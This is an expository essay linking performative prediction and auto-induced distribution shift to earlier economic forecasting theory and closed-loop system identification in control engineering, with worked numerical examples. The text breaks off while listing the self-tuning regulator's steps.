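# Auto-induced distribution shift and performative prediction as closed-loop identification problems

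## Predictions that change their own outcomes: the problem and its first statements, 1928–1954

Performative prediction is prediction that influences the outcome it forecasts. For example, a video platform estimates how long people will watch each video and puts the videos with the highest estimates at the top of the screen, where viewers are more likely to start them and keep watching. The platform then fits a new model to the recorded viewing and ranks the videos again. The new model's estimates therefore partly reflect where the old model placed each video.

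Economists first described the problem of predictions that change their own outcomes in the 1920s, when writing about business forecasts. Control engineers met a closely related problem in the 1970s. They wanted to estimate how a furnace or a chemical process responds to its inputs, but often had records only from periods when an automatic controller was setting those inputs. They call this task closed-loop identification. Machine learning researchers began studying the problem in the 2010s, as recommender feedback, as auto-induced distributional shift (a change in a learner's data caused by the learner's own outputs) and, since 2020, as performative prediction.

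A prediction can also make its own outcome less likely. In a traffic example from *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a service predicts a clear road, drivers switch to it, and the road fills. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) includes the case of a job centre in Bavaria that gives training places to unemployed people with a high predicted risk of long-term unemployment. If the training works, some of the people with the highest risk scores find jobs quickly, and their scores look too high in the next year's data.

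In machine learning, distribution shift means any difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. Most work on the subject looks for causes outside the model, such as a change of season or a recession. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, call such shift exogenous and distinguish it from the endogenous shift that the deployed model causes. They argue that the two are mixed in practice. For example, a cartoon's watch time may rise both because of school holidays and because the platform's prediction put it at the top of the screen, but the log records only the total increase.

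### A running example

Suppose the platform issues one number, p, as its prediction of the average watch time of a video in minutes, and suppose the audience responds like this:

average outcome = s + b p

Individual viewings scatter around that average as noise. The baseline s is what people would watch if the platform predicted zero. The feedback strength b is the change in the average outcome per unit change in the deployed prediction. If b is zero, the prediction doesn't affect the outcome, as in astronomy. A positive b pulls the outcome towards the forecast, as with the videos, and a negative b pushes it away, as with the roads. The tutorial *Introduction to Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic, 2024) uses an example of the same form, with feedback strengths of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9.

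Retraining means fitting a new model to the data produced under the last one, deploying it, and repeating. For a model that consists of a single number, the best fit in squared error is the mean of the data. With enough data to average out the noise, then,

p(t+1) = s + b p(t)

If s = 2, b = 0.5 and the first prediction is 0, people watch for 2 minutes on average, so the next prediction is 2. Because of that prediction, the platform gives the video a better place, and the average rises to 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3. The predictions run 0, 2, 3, 3.5 and approach 4, where they settle because a prediction of 4 produces an average of 4. At that point the model has no average error, but 2 of the 4 minutes result from where the platform placed the video.

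The number b combines the platform's ranking rule, which turns a prediction into a position on the screen, with the audience's response to that position. An engineer who changes the ranking rule therefore changes b, even if viewers' tastes stay the same.

### The same loop in an engineer's terms

Control engineers call the system being acted on the plant, and the rule that turns measurements into actions the controller. *When does a control system compute?* (2026) describes the cycle between them. The controller compares the plant's current output with a reference value and computes the next signal, which moves the plant to a new state and produces a new output. Engineers call this a closed loop because the plant's output and the controller's actions affect each other. In an open loop, the actions follow a plan fixed beforehand. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that such a plan cannot correct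 errors that appear only after it has started.

| Term | Furnace | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | the furnace | the audience, reached through the ranking rule |
| Input | the fuel supply | the deployed prediction p |
| Output | the measured temperature | the average watch time |
| Controller | the thermostat | the retraining step |
| Disturbance | a draught, sensor noise | noise in viewing, and movements of s that p did not cause |
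| Reference | the temperature on the dial | none |

The largest flaw in the comparison is the empty cell in the last row. *Physical AI* describes a feedback controller as steering the plant towards a desired target. Retraining has no such target, and only adjusts the model so that predictions match outcomes, at whatever value the two agree. A thermostat set to 20 degrees is broken if it lets the room climb to 28, but a watch-time model whose predictions climb from 2 to 4 is working as designed. The platform's owners may well want more viewing, but the equation for p(t+1) has no term for that.

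It is also unclear which part of a real recommender is the controller. The deployed model turns a viewer's history into a ranking many times a day, which forms one feedback loop. Retraining changes the model, which forms a slower loop around the first. The running example has no viewer histories, so it has only the slower loop, and the retraining step must be the controller.

The basic framework of performative prediction also leaves out memory. A furnace that burned hard an hour ago is still warm, and engineers include that in their models of it. In the basic framework, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes, the environment always reacts to a model as if no other model had come before. The running example shares this simplification, but real audiences form habits, and a video that spent a month at the top of the screen may keep some of its viewers after it moves down.

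### Does it settle, is the resting point good, and can anyone measure b?

These questions are easy to run together, and an answer to one settles very little about the others.

Each round of retraining multiplies the prediction's distance from the resting point by b, so in the example the distance goes 4, 2, 1, 0.5. If b lies between −1 and 1, the predictions approach the resting point, s / (1 − b). If b is outside that range, they move further away each round. When b is negative, the predictions land on alternate sides of the resting point. With s = 2 and b = −0.5, they go 0, 2, 1, 1.5, 1.25 and approach 1.33.

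Whether the resting point is good depends on the goal. In the running example, 4 is the most accurate prediction the platform could deploy, provided the noise is the same size at every p, because any other prediction differs from its own average outcome by 2 − 0.5p. That result depends on the example's simplicity. In general, a model can be the best fit to the data it produces (a performatively stable point) while another model would have a lower loss on the data that it would itself produce. Accuracy is also not the only standard, since a dull video that holds people for four minutes because of its place on the screen may have displaced a better one.

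Measuring b is a problem of identification, the engineering term for estimating a plant from its recorded inputs and outputs. Suppose the loop has settled, and the log holds a million viewings, all at a prediction of 4 and averaging 4. The values s = 2 and b = 0.5 fit this log. So do s = 4 and b = 0, which would mean the platform has no influence, and s = 6 and b = −0.5, which would mean its forecasts drive viewers away. Another million such viewings would give a more precise average but no more information about b. A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the observed data determines it uniquely, so b is not identifiable from this log. The log lacks excitation, which is enough variation in the inputs to distinguish the candidate plants.

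The early rounds give a valid estimate of b only if s stayed constant between them. A prediction of 0 went with an average of 2 and a prediction of 2 with an average of 3, which gives a slope of 0.5. But endogenous and exogenous shift can produce the same data. If b were zero and the video were slowly becoming popular on its own, with s moving from 2 to 3 to 3.5 to 3.75, the retrained predictions and the averages would match the original ones in every round.

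One solution is to vary the input on purpose. During the same week, the platform could rank the video as if the prediction were 4 for a random half of its users and 5 for the other half. With the original values, the averages would be 4 and 4.5 minutes. Both halves share the same s, so the half-minute difference is b. Engineers do much the same when they inject an outside signal into a running feedback loop. The setting of *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) includes such a signal, an "external excitation" added to the controller's feedback.

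### Morgenstern's doubt

The economists who first wrote about forecasts that alter their own outcomes asked whether a public forecast could come true at all, not how to measure b. In *Wirtschaftsprognose* (Economic Forecasting, 1928), the Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory with John von Neumann, thought that it could not. He wrote the book while visiting Harvard, where the Harvard Economic Service was then forecasting American business from a set of curves known as A, B and C.

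Friedman's *Fortune Tellers* (2014) reports two complaints in Morgenstern's book. The first was that an economy is too complex for the regular patterns that the Harvard forecasters were looking for. Better theory and more data might in time have answered that complaint, but not the second, which was that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure". People who believe a slump is coming may cancel orders, which brings it on sooner or makes it deeper, or someone may take measures that prevent it. Predicting an eclipse has no effect on the moon, and Morgenstern thought the problem was peculiar to the social world, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner stress in their account.

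Morgenstern took his illustration from Sherlock Holmes. Holmes is running from Professor Moriarty, and each man tries to guess what the other will do, knowing that the other is guessing too. Every conclusion about the rival's move therefore gives a reason to revise it. Morgenstern saw this as an endless chain of conjectures, and he thought that having more than two players would make it worse.

The running example suggests that an endless chain of reactions does not by itself rule out a correct forecast. Suppose a forecaster works out the reactions on paper before publishing anything. She finds that a forecast of 0 would bring about 2, a forecast of 2 would bring about 3, and so on without end. These are the same numbers that retraining produces, and they converge to 4. If she publishes 4, she will be right. Holmes's case differs because his reaction jumps. A public forecast that he will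 take one route makes him take the other, and no route lies halfway between them where forecast and action could match.

### The replies of 1954

Two 1954 papers formalized this difference as a theorem. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) presents both as responses to the sociologist Robert Merton, whose 1948 essay had made self-fulfilling prophecies a topic in the social sciences. The history is probably less simple, since Herbert Simon, who wrote one of the papers, said he had learned of the problem from Friedrich Hayek.

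Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, began by distinguishing private predictions, which are not published and so do not affect the outcome, from public ones, which can change what people do. Their example was the market for an ordinary commodity, where suppliers decide how much to produce based on the price they expect. If suppliers believe a published price forecast, they change their output, which changes the price. R(p) denotes the outcome when the forecaster publishes p. In the running example R(p) is s + b p, but in general its graph can have any shape. A public forecast comes true if R(p) = p, which means that p is a fixed point of R.

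In *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions*, Simon asked the same question about votes. A published forecast can draw voters to the leading candidate (a bandwagon effect) or to the trailing one (an underdog effect).

Both papers relied on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, but school calculus is enough when the forecast is a single number. Suppose the forecast p and the resulting outcome R(p) are both shares between 0 and 1. At p = 0, the gap R(p) − p is R(0), which cannot be negative, and at p = 1 it is R(1) − 1, which cannot be positive. If R is continuous, meaning that its graph has no jumps, the gap must therefore be zero for some p, and that forecast comes true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present the argument as a drawing exercise: nobody can draw a line from the left edge of a square to its right edge without lifting the pencil or touching the diagonal.

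A hypothetical election illustrates the theorem. A candidate would win 60 per cent of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but each point by which a published forecast exceeds 50 lowers her share by 0.4 points, because some of her supporters stop worrying. If a pollster publishes the private forecast of 60, she gets 56, whereas if the pollster publishes 57.1, she gets about 57.1 and the forecast is correct. Grunberg and Modigliani could therefore conclude that the serious difficulties of social prediction are those of private prediction, because a forecaster who knows what would happen without a published forecast, and how people react to one, can allow for the reaction.

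Much of the later argument has been about continuity. The cosmologist John Barrow objected, in a letter to the Times Higher Education, that Brouwer's theorem does not apply to discrete choices such as votes. He is right mathematically, but this matters little for a large electorate. If moving the forecast by one vote never changes the result by more than 99 votes, the same crossing argument yields a forecast that is wrong by at most 50 votes. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* reports Richard Henshel's objection that people may not react smoothly in the first place, which seems more serious for this kind of forecasting.

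[Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "Richard Henshel's objection, which *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* reports, is more serious: people may not react smoothly in the first place."]

Suppose a candidate gets 40 per cent of the vote if the forecast puts her above 50, because her supporters stay at home, and 60 per cent otherwise, because they turn out. No single forecast can then come true. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, addresses such cases by letting the forecaster randomise. If the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 50 and 50.1, the forecasts and the results both average about 50, although each forecast misses by about 10 points. Perdomo proves that, in general, it is always possible to make forecasts that match outcomes on average, but that such forecasts can still explain none of the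 variation in those outcomes.

Uncertainty weakens the theorem in another way. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a whole economy under uncertainty and found that, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

The 1954 argument gives no way to find a fixed point, even where one exists. Take s = 5 and b = −1.5. A forecast of 2 would come true, but retraining from 1.9 gives 2.15, then 1.775, then about 2.34, moving further from 2 each time. A forecaster could calculate the 2 directly if she knew R. But Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that she would need to know every equation of the market, including how far suppliers will believe her, and that she may never learn the correct forecast even though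 it exists.

Simon had reason to notice the gap because he knew the engineers' tools. In *On the Application of Servomechanism Theory in the Study of Production Control* (1952), he had already used the theory of servomechanisms, devices that steer themselves by feedback, to design rules for setting a factory's rate of production. According to Klein's *The Cold War Hot House for Modeling Strategies at the Carnegie Institute*, the military sponsors of Simon's group wanted such work to produce a rule that a manager could set up in a few hours with a desk calculator and a clerk could rerun in five minutes each month, not just a proof that a solution existed.

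Perdomo's method comes closer to that standard, since it needs only the forecasts and the outcomes that follow them, and its error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations. It can find a forecast that stays accurate once published without first estimating R. Measuring how much of an outcome the forecast caused still requires estimating R. A pollster with a long run of successes will have difficulty doing this, because her forecasts and results agree at every point in her record, and many response functions pass through those points.

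## Estimating a system while a controller is running, 1970s–1999

An engineer with the logs of a well-run furnace is in much the same position as the successful pollster. The thermostat has kept the temperature close to its setting, and nearly every change in the fuel supply was a response to an earlier change in temperature.

Engineers often cannot switch the controller off to get cleaner data. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, cite security and production reasons, and add that feedback may be inherent in economic and biological systems. Some plants are also unstable without a controller. According to Linköping University's *Computer Exercises in System Identification* (2023), the most common reason for using closed-loop data is probably that the data were recorded during normal operation, with the controller on.

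Feedback causes two separate problems. Ordinary regression can give a wrong estimate of the plant even when the data are sufficient to find the right one. Sometimes, though, many different plants fit the recorded data equally well, so no method of analysis can distinguish between them.

### Why ordinary regression goes wrong

Let y be the temperature of the furnace and u its fuel supply, both measured as deviations from their usual levels. Suppose that

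y = g u + v

u = r − k y

Here g is the plant's response, which the engineer wants to estimate. The disturbance v might be a draught. The controller's gain k is the amount of fuel it removes per degree of excess heat, and r is any change in the fuel that comes from outside the loop, such as an operator moving the dial. The example uses g = 2, k = 0.5 and a disturbance with variance 1. It treats both responses as instantaneous, so both equations hold at every moment.

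A regression of y on u recovers g only if u and v are uncorrelated. The thermostat makes them correlated by doing its job, because a cold draught lowers the temperature and the thermostat then adds fuel. Solving the two equations shows how much of the disturbance ends up in the input:

y = (g r + v) / (1 + g k) = r + 0.5 v

u = (r − k v) / (1 + g k) = 0.5 r − 0.25 v

The regression slope is the covariance of y and u divided by the variance of u. With R for the variance of r and V for the variance of v, it comes to

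slope = (g R − k V) / (R + k² V)

If nobody touches the dial, R is zero and the slope is −1/k, which is −2, while the true value is +2. Every point in the log then lies exactly on the controller's line, u = −0.5 y, so the fit is perfect but the slope does not depend on g. An engineer who trusted the fit would conclude that extra fuel cools the furnace. The slope is 1.2 if r has variance 1 and about 1.89 if r has variance 9. The regression approaches these values as the log grows, so collecting more of the same data does not remove the error.

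Gustavsson and colleagues credit several earlier writers, including the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, with noting that some standard methods return the inverse of the feedback in this way. For plants with dynamics, the same mixture arises at each frequency. Spectral analysis estimates a plant's response one frequency at a time. Enqvist gives the limit of this estimate in *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems*, and his formula matches the slope above once a sign error in its denominator is corrected. The estimate is close to the plant at frequencies where the outside signal dominates and close to the negative inverse of the controller where the disturbance dominates.

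The outside signal also provides a remedy. If r is unrelated to the draughts, it can affect y only through the fuel. In the example, each unit of r raises y by 1 and u by 0.5, and their ratio is 2, the correct g. Statisticians call a variable like r an instrument. It must move the input and have no connection with the disturbance except through the loop. If an operator turns up the dial whenever she feels a draught, the dial setting is not a valid instrument.

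A weak instrument makes the estimate imprecise. In this example the standard error of the ratio is roughly (1 + g k) times the square root of V / (N R), where N is the number of observations. With 10,000 observations and R = 1, it is about 0.02. If the operator moves the dial so little that R = 0.01, it rises to about 0.2, and the engineer needs a hundred times as many observations to regain the original precision.

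Economists had met the problem three decades before the control engineers' survey. In *The Statistical Implications of a System of Simultaneous Equations* (1943), the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo showed that least squares applied to one equation at a time can mislead when several equations jointly determine the variables. In a market, for example, each recorded price and quantity lies on both the buyers' curve and the sellers' curve, so a line fitted to the records need not follow either. A harvest failure that shifts only the sellers' curve moves the market along the buyers' curve and reveals that curve's slope, just as turning the dial shifts the controller's equation but not the plant's. The main practical difference is that a furnace engineer can usually choose r or change k, while an economist mostly has to wait for an event such as a bad harvest.

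### When many plants fit the same record

The furnace above has no memory. A slightly more realistic one keeps some of its heat from one reading to the next, and responds to fuel with a delay of one step:

y(t) = a y(t−1) + g u(t−1) + e(t)

u(t) = −k y(t)

The shocks e(t) are white noise, meaning that no shock is correlated with any other. There is no outside signal. Putting the second equation into the first gives

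y(t) = (a − g k) y(t−1) + e(t)

The log therefore determines only a − g k. Suppose the true values are a = 0.9 and g = 0.5, and the gain k is 1. The log then shows a coefficient of 0.4. A furnace with a = 0.4 and g = 0, in which fuel has no effect, fits just as well. So does one with a = 1.4 and g = 1, which would overheat without limit if someone disconnected the thermostat.

Knowing the controller's gain k does not help, as Gustavsson and colleagues note in their version of this example, although knowing a would. The controller keeps u(t−1) + k y(t−1) at zero, so adding c times this sum to the plant's equation does not change its predictions, for any c. This addition turns a into a + c k and g into g + c, so a line of candidate plants makes identical predictions.

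A change of gain breaks the tie. If the engineer runs the furnace with k = 1 for a while and then with k = 0.4, the two stretches of the log give coefficients of 0.4 and 0.7:

a − 1.0 g = 0.4

a − 0.4 g = 0.7

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 0.6 g = 0.3, so g = 0.5 and a = 0.9. Pelckmans (2010), in *System Identification, Lecture 8*, proves for this plant that the solution is unique if and only if the two gains differ. In practice, the gains should differ by a good margin. If each coefficient is off by up to 0.01, the error in g could reach about 0.03 with gains of 1 and 0.4, but 0.2 with gains of 1 and 0.9.

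The engineer may not need to change anything if the controller itself has a delay or a memory. Suppose the thermostat reacts to the previous reading, so that u(t) = −k y(t−1), again with k = 1. The temperature now follows

y(t) = 0.9 y(t−1) − 0.5 y(t−2) + e(t)

The coefficient on the latest reading is a, and the coefficient on the one before it is −g k. The log also contains the fuel supply, so the engineer can read k from it and gets g = 0.5. The earlier trick of adding zero no longer works, because the controller now holds u(t−1) + k y(t−2) at zero, and adding that to the plant's equation would introduce a y(t−2) term, which the equation for this kind of furnace does not have. A controller that takes its previous action into account has a similar effect.

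This last solution relies heavily on the assumption that only one past reading affects the furnace's next reading. A furnace in which the past two readings matter, with coefficients 0.9 and −0.5, and fuel has no effect, would produce the same log. Gustavsson and colleagues stress that no test on the data can detect the mistake, so the engineer has to learn the order of the plant (roughly, how many past readings matter) elsewhere, such as from the physics of the furnace. Switching the gain or adding an outside signal depends less on knowing the order.

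### The conditions set out in 1976 and 1977

Gustavsson and colleagues wrote their survey for a 1976 symposium in Tbilisi, and *Automatica* published it in 1977. They wanted to clear up "some confusion" about whether a plant can be identified in closed loop, and they attributed the confusion to the fact that some common methods fail there. Correlation analysis and spectral analysis do fail when applied directly to the input and output, but that does not make the data useless.

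The paper therefore distinguished the experiment from the method of analysis, and treated the choice of model separately from both. The distinction matters in practice because an engineer who has chosen a bad method or model can try another on the same data, but if the experiment did not produce enough information, she has to run it again.

Their main results concern prediction-error methods. Such a method uses each model in a candidate family to predict the next output from past inputs and outputs, then picks the model with the smallest prediction errors. In the direct form, the engineer ignores the feedback and treats the log as if it came from an open-loop experiment.

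Regression gave the mistaken slope of −2 earlier, but it can work for the furnace with memory because that furnace responds with a delay. The controller set u(t−1) before the shock e(t) arrived, so the two are uncorrelated, even though u(t−1) reflects every earlier shock. A regression of y(t) on y(t−1) and u(t−1) then converges to the right values, provided the controller has not made u(t−1) an exact linear function of y(t−1). The instantaneous furnace has no such delay, so regression fails there even when the operator moves the dial. Gustavsson and colleagues therefore assume a delay somewhere in the loop, in the plant or in the controller.

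Given the delay, an outside signal is sufficient if it is persistently exciting, meaning that no fixed combination of its recent values is always zero. White noise meets this condition for any number of values, but a constant signal fails it for two successive values because their difference is always zero. With as many independent outside signals as the plant has inputs, the direct method finds the plant whatever the linear feedback is. The engineer doesn't need to measure the outside signals, which can be unrecorded dial movements or noise inside the controller, as long as the log contains the input that reached the plant.

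An engineer who isn't allowed to add a signal can switch between controllers instead, as in the example with gains of 1 and 0.4. A plant with n inputs and m outputs requires at least 1 + n/m different linear controllers, so two are needed if n = m, and three if there are four inputs and two outputs. The controllers must also differ in a suitable way, which is a mild requirement for two controllers when n = m. Gustavsson and colleagues thought switching was especially useful when the output has to stay within narrow limits, since finding several acceptable controllers may be easier than finding one good enough to leave room for an added disturbance.

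The hardest case is a single fixed, noise-free linear controller with no outside signal. Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung (1975), in *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop*, derived conditions that are both necessary and sufficient for plants with one input and one output. In the form that the 1976 survey gives, the plant is identifiable within the chosen family of models if and only if

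max(nF − nB, nG + d − nA) ≥ nP

Here nA and nB are the numbers of past outputs and past inputs in the plant's equation, and d is any delay in the plant beyond the usual single step. The controller uses nF past inputs and nG past outputs, not counting the current output. Finally, nP is the number of factors that cancel because the noise dynamics share them with the closed-loop dynamics. The furnace with memory has nA = nB = 1 and d = nP = 0. With the plain thermostat, nF and nG are zero, so the left side is −1 and the condition fails. With the delayed thermostat, nG is 1, so the left side is 0 and the condition holds. The condition would also hold with the plain thermostat if the furnace itself had an extra step of delay.

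The results so far assume unlimited data. Many engineers suspected that closed-loop estimates would be poor in practice even where they were possible in principle, because good control suppresses the variation needed for estimation. Gustavsson and colleagues considered the usual comparison between open-loop and closed-loop experiments unfair. They argued that experiments are often limited by how much the output may vary, so a fair comparison holds that amount fixed.

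With the controller off, the shocks alone give the furnace's temperature a variance of 1 / (1 − 0.81), or about 5.3. If the product spoils when the variance exceeds 2, the engineer cannot run an open-loop experiment. A gain of 1.8 cancels the effect of the previous temperature and brings the variance down to 1. The engineer can then add an outside signal of variance 4 to the fuel, which contributes 0.25 × 4 = 1 and brings the total to the limit. For first-order plants, the survey shows that feedback plus white noise achieves the best possible accuracy under a limit on output variance, and that open-loop experiments generally cannot match it. Söderström, Ljung and Gustavsson (1975), in *On the Accuracy Problem in Identification*, had already reported that closed-loop experiments can be more accurate under such a limit. If the limit applies to the input instead, an open-loop experiment can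 do equally well in the survey's example.

The best experiment depends on the plant that the engineer is trying to identify. As a rule of thumb, Gustavsson and colleagues suggested reducing the output's variance as far as possible with a controller based on current knowledge, then adding a disturbance until the variance reaches its permitted level. Forssell's thesis *Closed-loop Identification* later gave explicit formulas for the best controller and reference signal when both input and output variance are limited.

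Two experiments in the survey applied the direct method to a loaded supertanker of 255,000 tons deadweight, the *Sea Swift*, in the Indian Ocean. Researchers recorded how the ship responded to its rudder for 78 minutes in open loop, and for 59 minutes with a proportional controller steering and an added disturbance on the rudder. The heading varied only a quarter as much in the closed-loop run, yet the two models agreed closely and had comparable estimated accuracy. Since nobody knew the ship's true dynamics, this agreement is only indirect evidence that the models were correct.

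In the other experiment, a metal ball rolled along a bar that a motor could tilt. The expected response was known from basic mechanics, since the ball's acceleration is proportional to the tilt. The ball quickly rolls off the end without a controller, so the researchers had to leave the controller on, and they moved its set point to make the ball roll back and forth. Using 20 seconds of data, the direct method recovered the expected response over a wide range of frequencies, but it did badly at very low ones.

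### Direct, indirect and joint approaches

The survey also named three ways of using closed-loop data, and later textbooks kept those names. By the 1990s there were many more named methods. Urban Forssell and Lennart Ljung's *Closed-loop identification revisited* (1999) brought them into one framework and showed that most are prediction-error methods with different parameterizations of the plant and the noise. The choice between them therefore depends largely on what the engineer is prepared to assume.

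| Approach | What the engineer needs | What she does | If the noise model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | u and y | predicts y from past u and y, ignoring the feedback | the estimate of the plant is usually biased |
| Indirect | r and y, and the exact controller | estimates the whole loop from r to y, then solves for the plant | the estimate still converges, with some loss of precision |
| Joint, with r measured | r, u and y | estimates how u and y each respond to r, then combines the two | the estimate still converges, with some loss of precision |
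| Joint, without r | u and y, and a fixed linear controller with noise of its own | models u and y together as driven by noise, then separates plant from controller | a wrong assumption about delays or noise correlation can give the wrong plant |

The direct approach requires no knowledge of the controller, which may be nonlinear or may change over time. In exchange, the engineer has to describe the disturbance well. The furnace with memory made this easy because its shocks were white noise, but real draughts last. Consider a plant with

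y(t) = u(t−1) + v(t), where v(t) = 0.5 v(t−1) + e(t)

and a controller u(t) = r(t) − 0.5 y(t), with r and e both white noise of variance 1. The true response to the input is 1. An engineer who treats v as white noise and regresses y(t) on u(t−1) gets 0.83. A draught at time t−1 changed the fuel through the controller, and half of the same draught is still there at time t, so the input and the disturbance are correlated despite the delay. With the controller off, the same regression with the same wrong noise model would give 1. This shortcut is therefore harmless in open loop and harmful in closed loop.

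A better noise model removes the error. Subtracting half the equation for y(t−1) from the equation for y(t) leaves only the new shock e(t) unexplained. The engineer can then regress y(t) on y(t−1), u(t−1) and u(t−2), and the coefficient on u(t−1) converges to 1. A stronger outside signal also reduces the error. When r has variance 9, even the crude regression gives 0.98. In Enqvist's general formula, the squared bias is the product of the squared error in the noise model, the share of the input that comes from feedback on noise, and the ratio of noise to input power. The bias is small at any frequency where one of these is small.

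Enqvist illustrates this with 10,000 simulated samples from a first-order plant whose disturbance has second-order dynamics. A model with the right form for the plant but white noise for the disturbance gave a biased estimate of the plant's response. Adding a noise model of the right order made the estimate accurate. A model using 50 past outputs and 100 past inputs, which can approximate any linear plant and disturbance, was also roughly accurate, and reducing it to first order improved the estimate further. An engineer who doesn't know the form of the disturbance can therefore still use the direct approach, given enough data to estimate the extra parameters.

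In the indirect approach, the engineer estimates the effect of r on y, which is an open-loop problem because nothing in the loop affects r. For the instantaneous furnace this effect is T = g / (1 + g k) = 1. She then solves for the plant:

g = T / (1 − k T) = 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2

The noise model now matters only for precision, but her estimate of g depends on the value of k she assumes. She gets 1.67 if she believes k is 0.4, and 2.5 if she believes it is 0.6. Real controllers often depart from their formulas, for instance when a valve is already fully open, and Enqvist notes that any such error makes the plant estimate less accurate. Strong control also makes the estimate more sensitive to errors in T. A small percentage error in T becomes a percentage error in g about 1 + g k times as large. That factor is 2 here but would be 11 with k = 5, because the loop's behaviour would then depend mostly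 on the controller and barely on the furnace.

Many industrial controllers contain an integrator, a component that keeps adjusting the input until the error is gone. *Closed-loop identification with an unstable or nonminimum phase controller* (Codrons, Anderson and Gevers, 2002) shows that if an engineer using such a controller recovers the plant from the response of the output to the set point, the model is guaranteed to be unstable under that controller, even though the real plant is stable under it. This happens because a term in the controller cancels a term in the loop's response in the exact equations, but an estimate from noisy data never cancels perfectly. Estimating the response of the input to the set point avoids the problem in this case. The direct approach guarantees neither stability nor instability, so the engineer has to check the model afterwards.

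In the joint approach with a measured r, r again serves as the instrument. The engineer finds that y moves by 1 and u by 0.5 per unit of r, and divides the first by the second to estimate a gain of 2. She needs no formula for the controller, though the usual versions assume that it is linear. In the two-stage variant, she first uses r to predict the input, then regresses y on the predicted input rather than the actual input. The prediction leaves out the part of the input that the disturbance caused, so any open-loop method works for the second stage. Econometricians call this procedure two-stage least squares. Its estimate has a higher variance than a well-specified direct estimate would, because the discarded part of the input still affects y and now counts as extra noise.

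A short calculation shows how close the approaches are. The direct method's prediction error is y − g u, filtered by the inverse of the noise model H. Since u = r − k y, that error equals

[(1 + g k) y − g r] / H

Now suppose the engineer writes the noise model as H = (1 + g k) H₁. The error becomes

[y − T r] / H₁

with T = g / (1 + g k) as before. This is exactly the error that the indirect method minimises. Ljung and Forssell (1999), in *An alternative motivation for the indirect approach to closed-loop identification*, used the role of the noise model to show how the direct method can avoid bias. The calculation also shows where the knowledge went: the engineer can write this noise model only if she knows k.

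In the remaining case, nobody recorded an outside signal and nobody knows the controller, which could be a human operator. Anderson and Gevers (1982), in *Identifiability of Linear Stochastic Systems Operating Under Linear Feedback*, studied what the joint approach can do in this case. The approach uses the joint spectrum of the input and output, which describes how they fluctuate, individually and together, across time. Many combinations of plant and controller can produce the same joint spectrum, but prior knowledge about which parts of the loop contain delays, and about whether the controller's noise is related to the plant's, rules out most of them. Anderson and Gevers proved that, for fixed linear feedback, the joint approach identifies the plant whenever the earlier conditions for the direct method hold, and in some further cases. The direct method can handle operators who change their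 habits during the record, but this result does not cover them.

### How complex the controller has to be

The condition for a single fixed controller suggests that complex controllers are more informative than simple ones. In *Closed-loop identification of MIMO systems*, Bazanella, Gevers and Mišković studied plants with several inputs and outputs. They showed that identification with a fixed linear controller does not require adding an outside signal to every reference, contrary to what an expert in the field had told them. If the controller is complex enough, no outside signal is needed at all.

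The older proofs were correct, but they used a demanding definition that Gustavsson and colleagues call strong system identifiability, under which the estimate must converge to the true plant for every family of models that contains it. Bazanella and colleagues argue that this requirement is too strong, because an engineer always works with one particular family. They separate two questions that the older definitions combined. A model structure is identifiable if different parameter values always give different models, which depends only on the equations. Data are informative for that structure if no two of its models make the same predictions from them, which depends on the plant, the controller and the outside signals. The engineer can then choose a structure first and check whether the controller is complex enough for it.

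Without outside signals, noise in the plant is the only source of information, and a precise estimate may take a very long time. Adding a signal to one or more references shortens the experiment. In a simulation with two inputs, two outputs and six unknown parameters, Bazanella and colleagues designed a signal for one reference and left the other at zero. They required the total variance of the parameter estimates, multiplied by the number of observations, to be at most 1. Over 500 simulated experiments with 1,000 observations each, they got 1.047. They attributed the small excess to the design formula, which is exact only for unlimited data. In *Informative data*, Gevers and colleagues then worked out the minimum richness the outside signal needs, in open and in closed loop. They were somewhat surprised that earlier work had given only sufficient conditions.

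The same reasoning applies to the video platform. Suppose the baseline s drifts around a fixed level, and its departure from that level is multiplied by c each round, apart from new shocks. If the platform retrains on the latest round only, the average outcome depends on the previous two averages with coefficients b + c and −bc. Swapping b and c leaves both coefficients unchanged. Coefficients of 1.3 and −0.4, for example, are consistent with a feedback strength b of 0.5 and a persistence c of 0.8, or the reverse, and no amount of data can show which is correct.

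If the platform instead retrains on the last two rounds pooled, its controller has a longer memory, and the average outcome depends on the previous three average outcomes, with coefficients c + b/2, b/2 − b c/2 and −b c/2. Subtracting the third coefficient from the second gives b/2, so b is identifiable without an experiment. But this holds only if tastes drift exactly as assumed, which the platform can't confirm from the log. An outside signal, such as a randomised prediction, would identify b without that assumption, which is why later researchers who measure the influence of deployed models look for one.

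## Controllers re-estimated from the data they produce, 1973–1998

The engineers in the previous section chose a controller, ran it and analysed the log afterwards. By the early 1970s, a small process computer could analyse the data between readings and change the controller immediately. Such a program works from data that its earlier estimates helped produce, so it is the closest counterpart in control engineering to a platform that keeps retraining its model.

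### The self-tuning regulator

Åström (1975), in *Self-Tuning Regulators*, reviewed his group's work in Lund on these programs. In principle, stochastic control theory can find the best way to run an unknown plant, allowing for the fact that each action also yields information. Engineers call this dual control, and Åström put its price at "exorbitant calculations". The self-tuning regulator leaves the value of information out of account and repeats four steps:

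1. Estimate the plant from the readings so far, usually by least squares.
2. Compute the controller that would be best if the estimate were exactly true.
3. Apply the action that this controller prescribes.
4. Record the plant's response and return to the first step.

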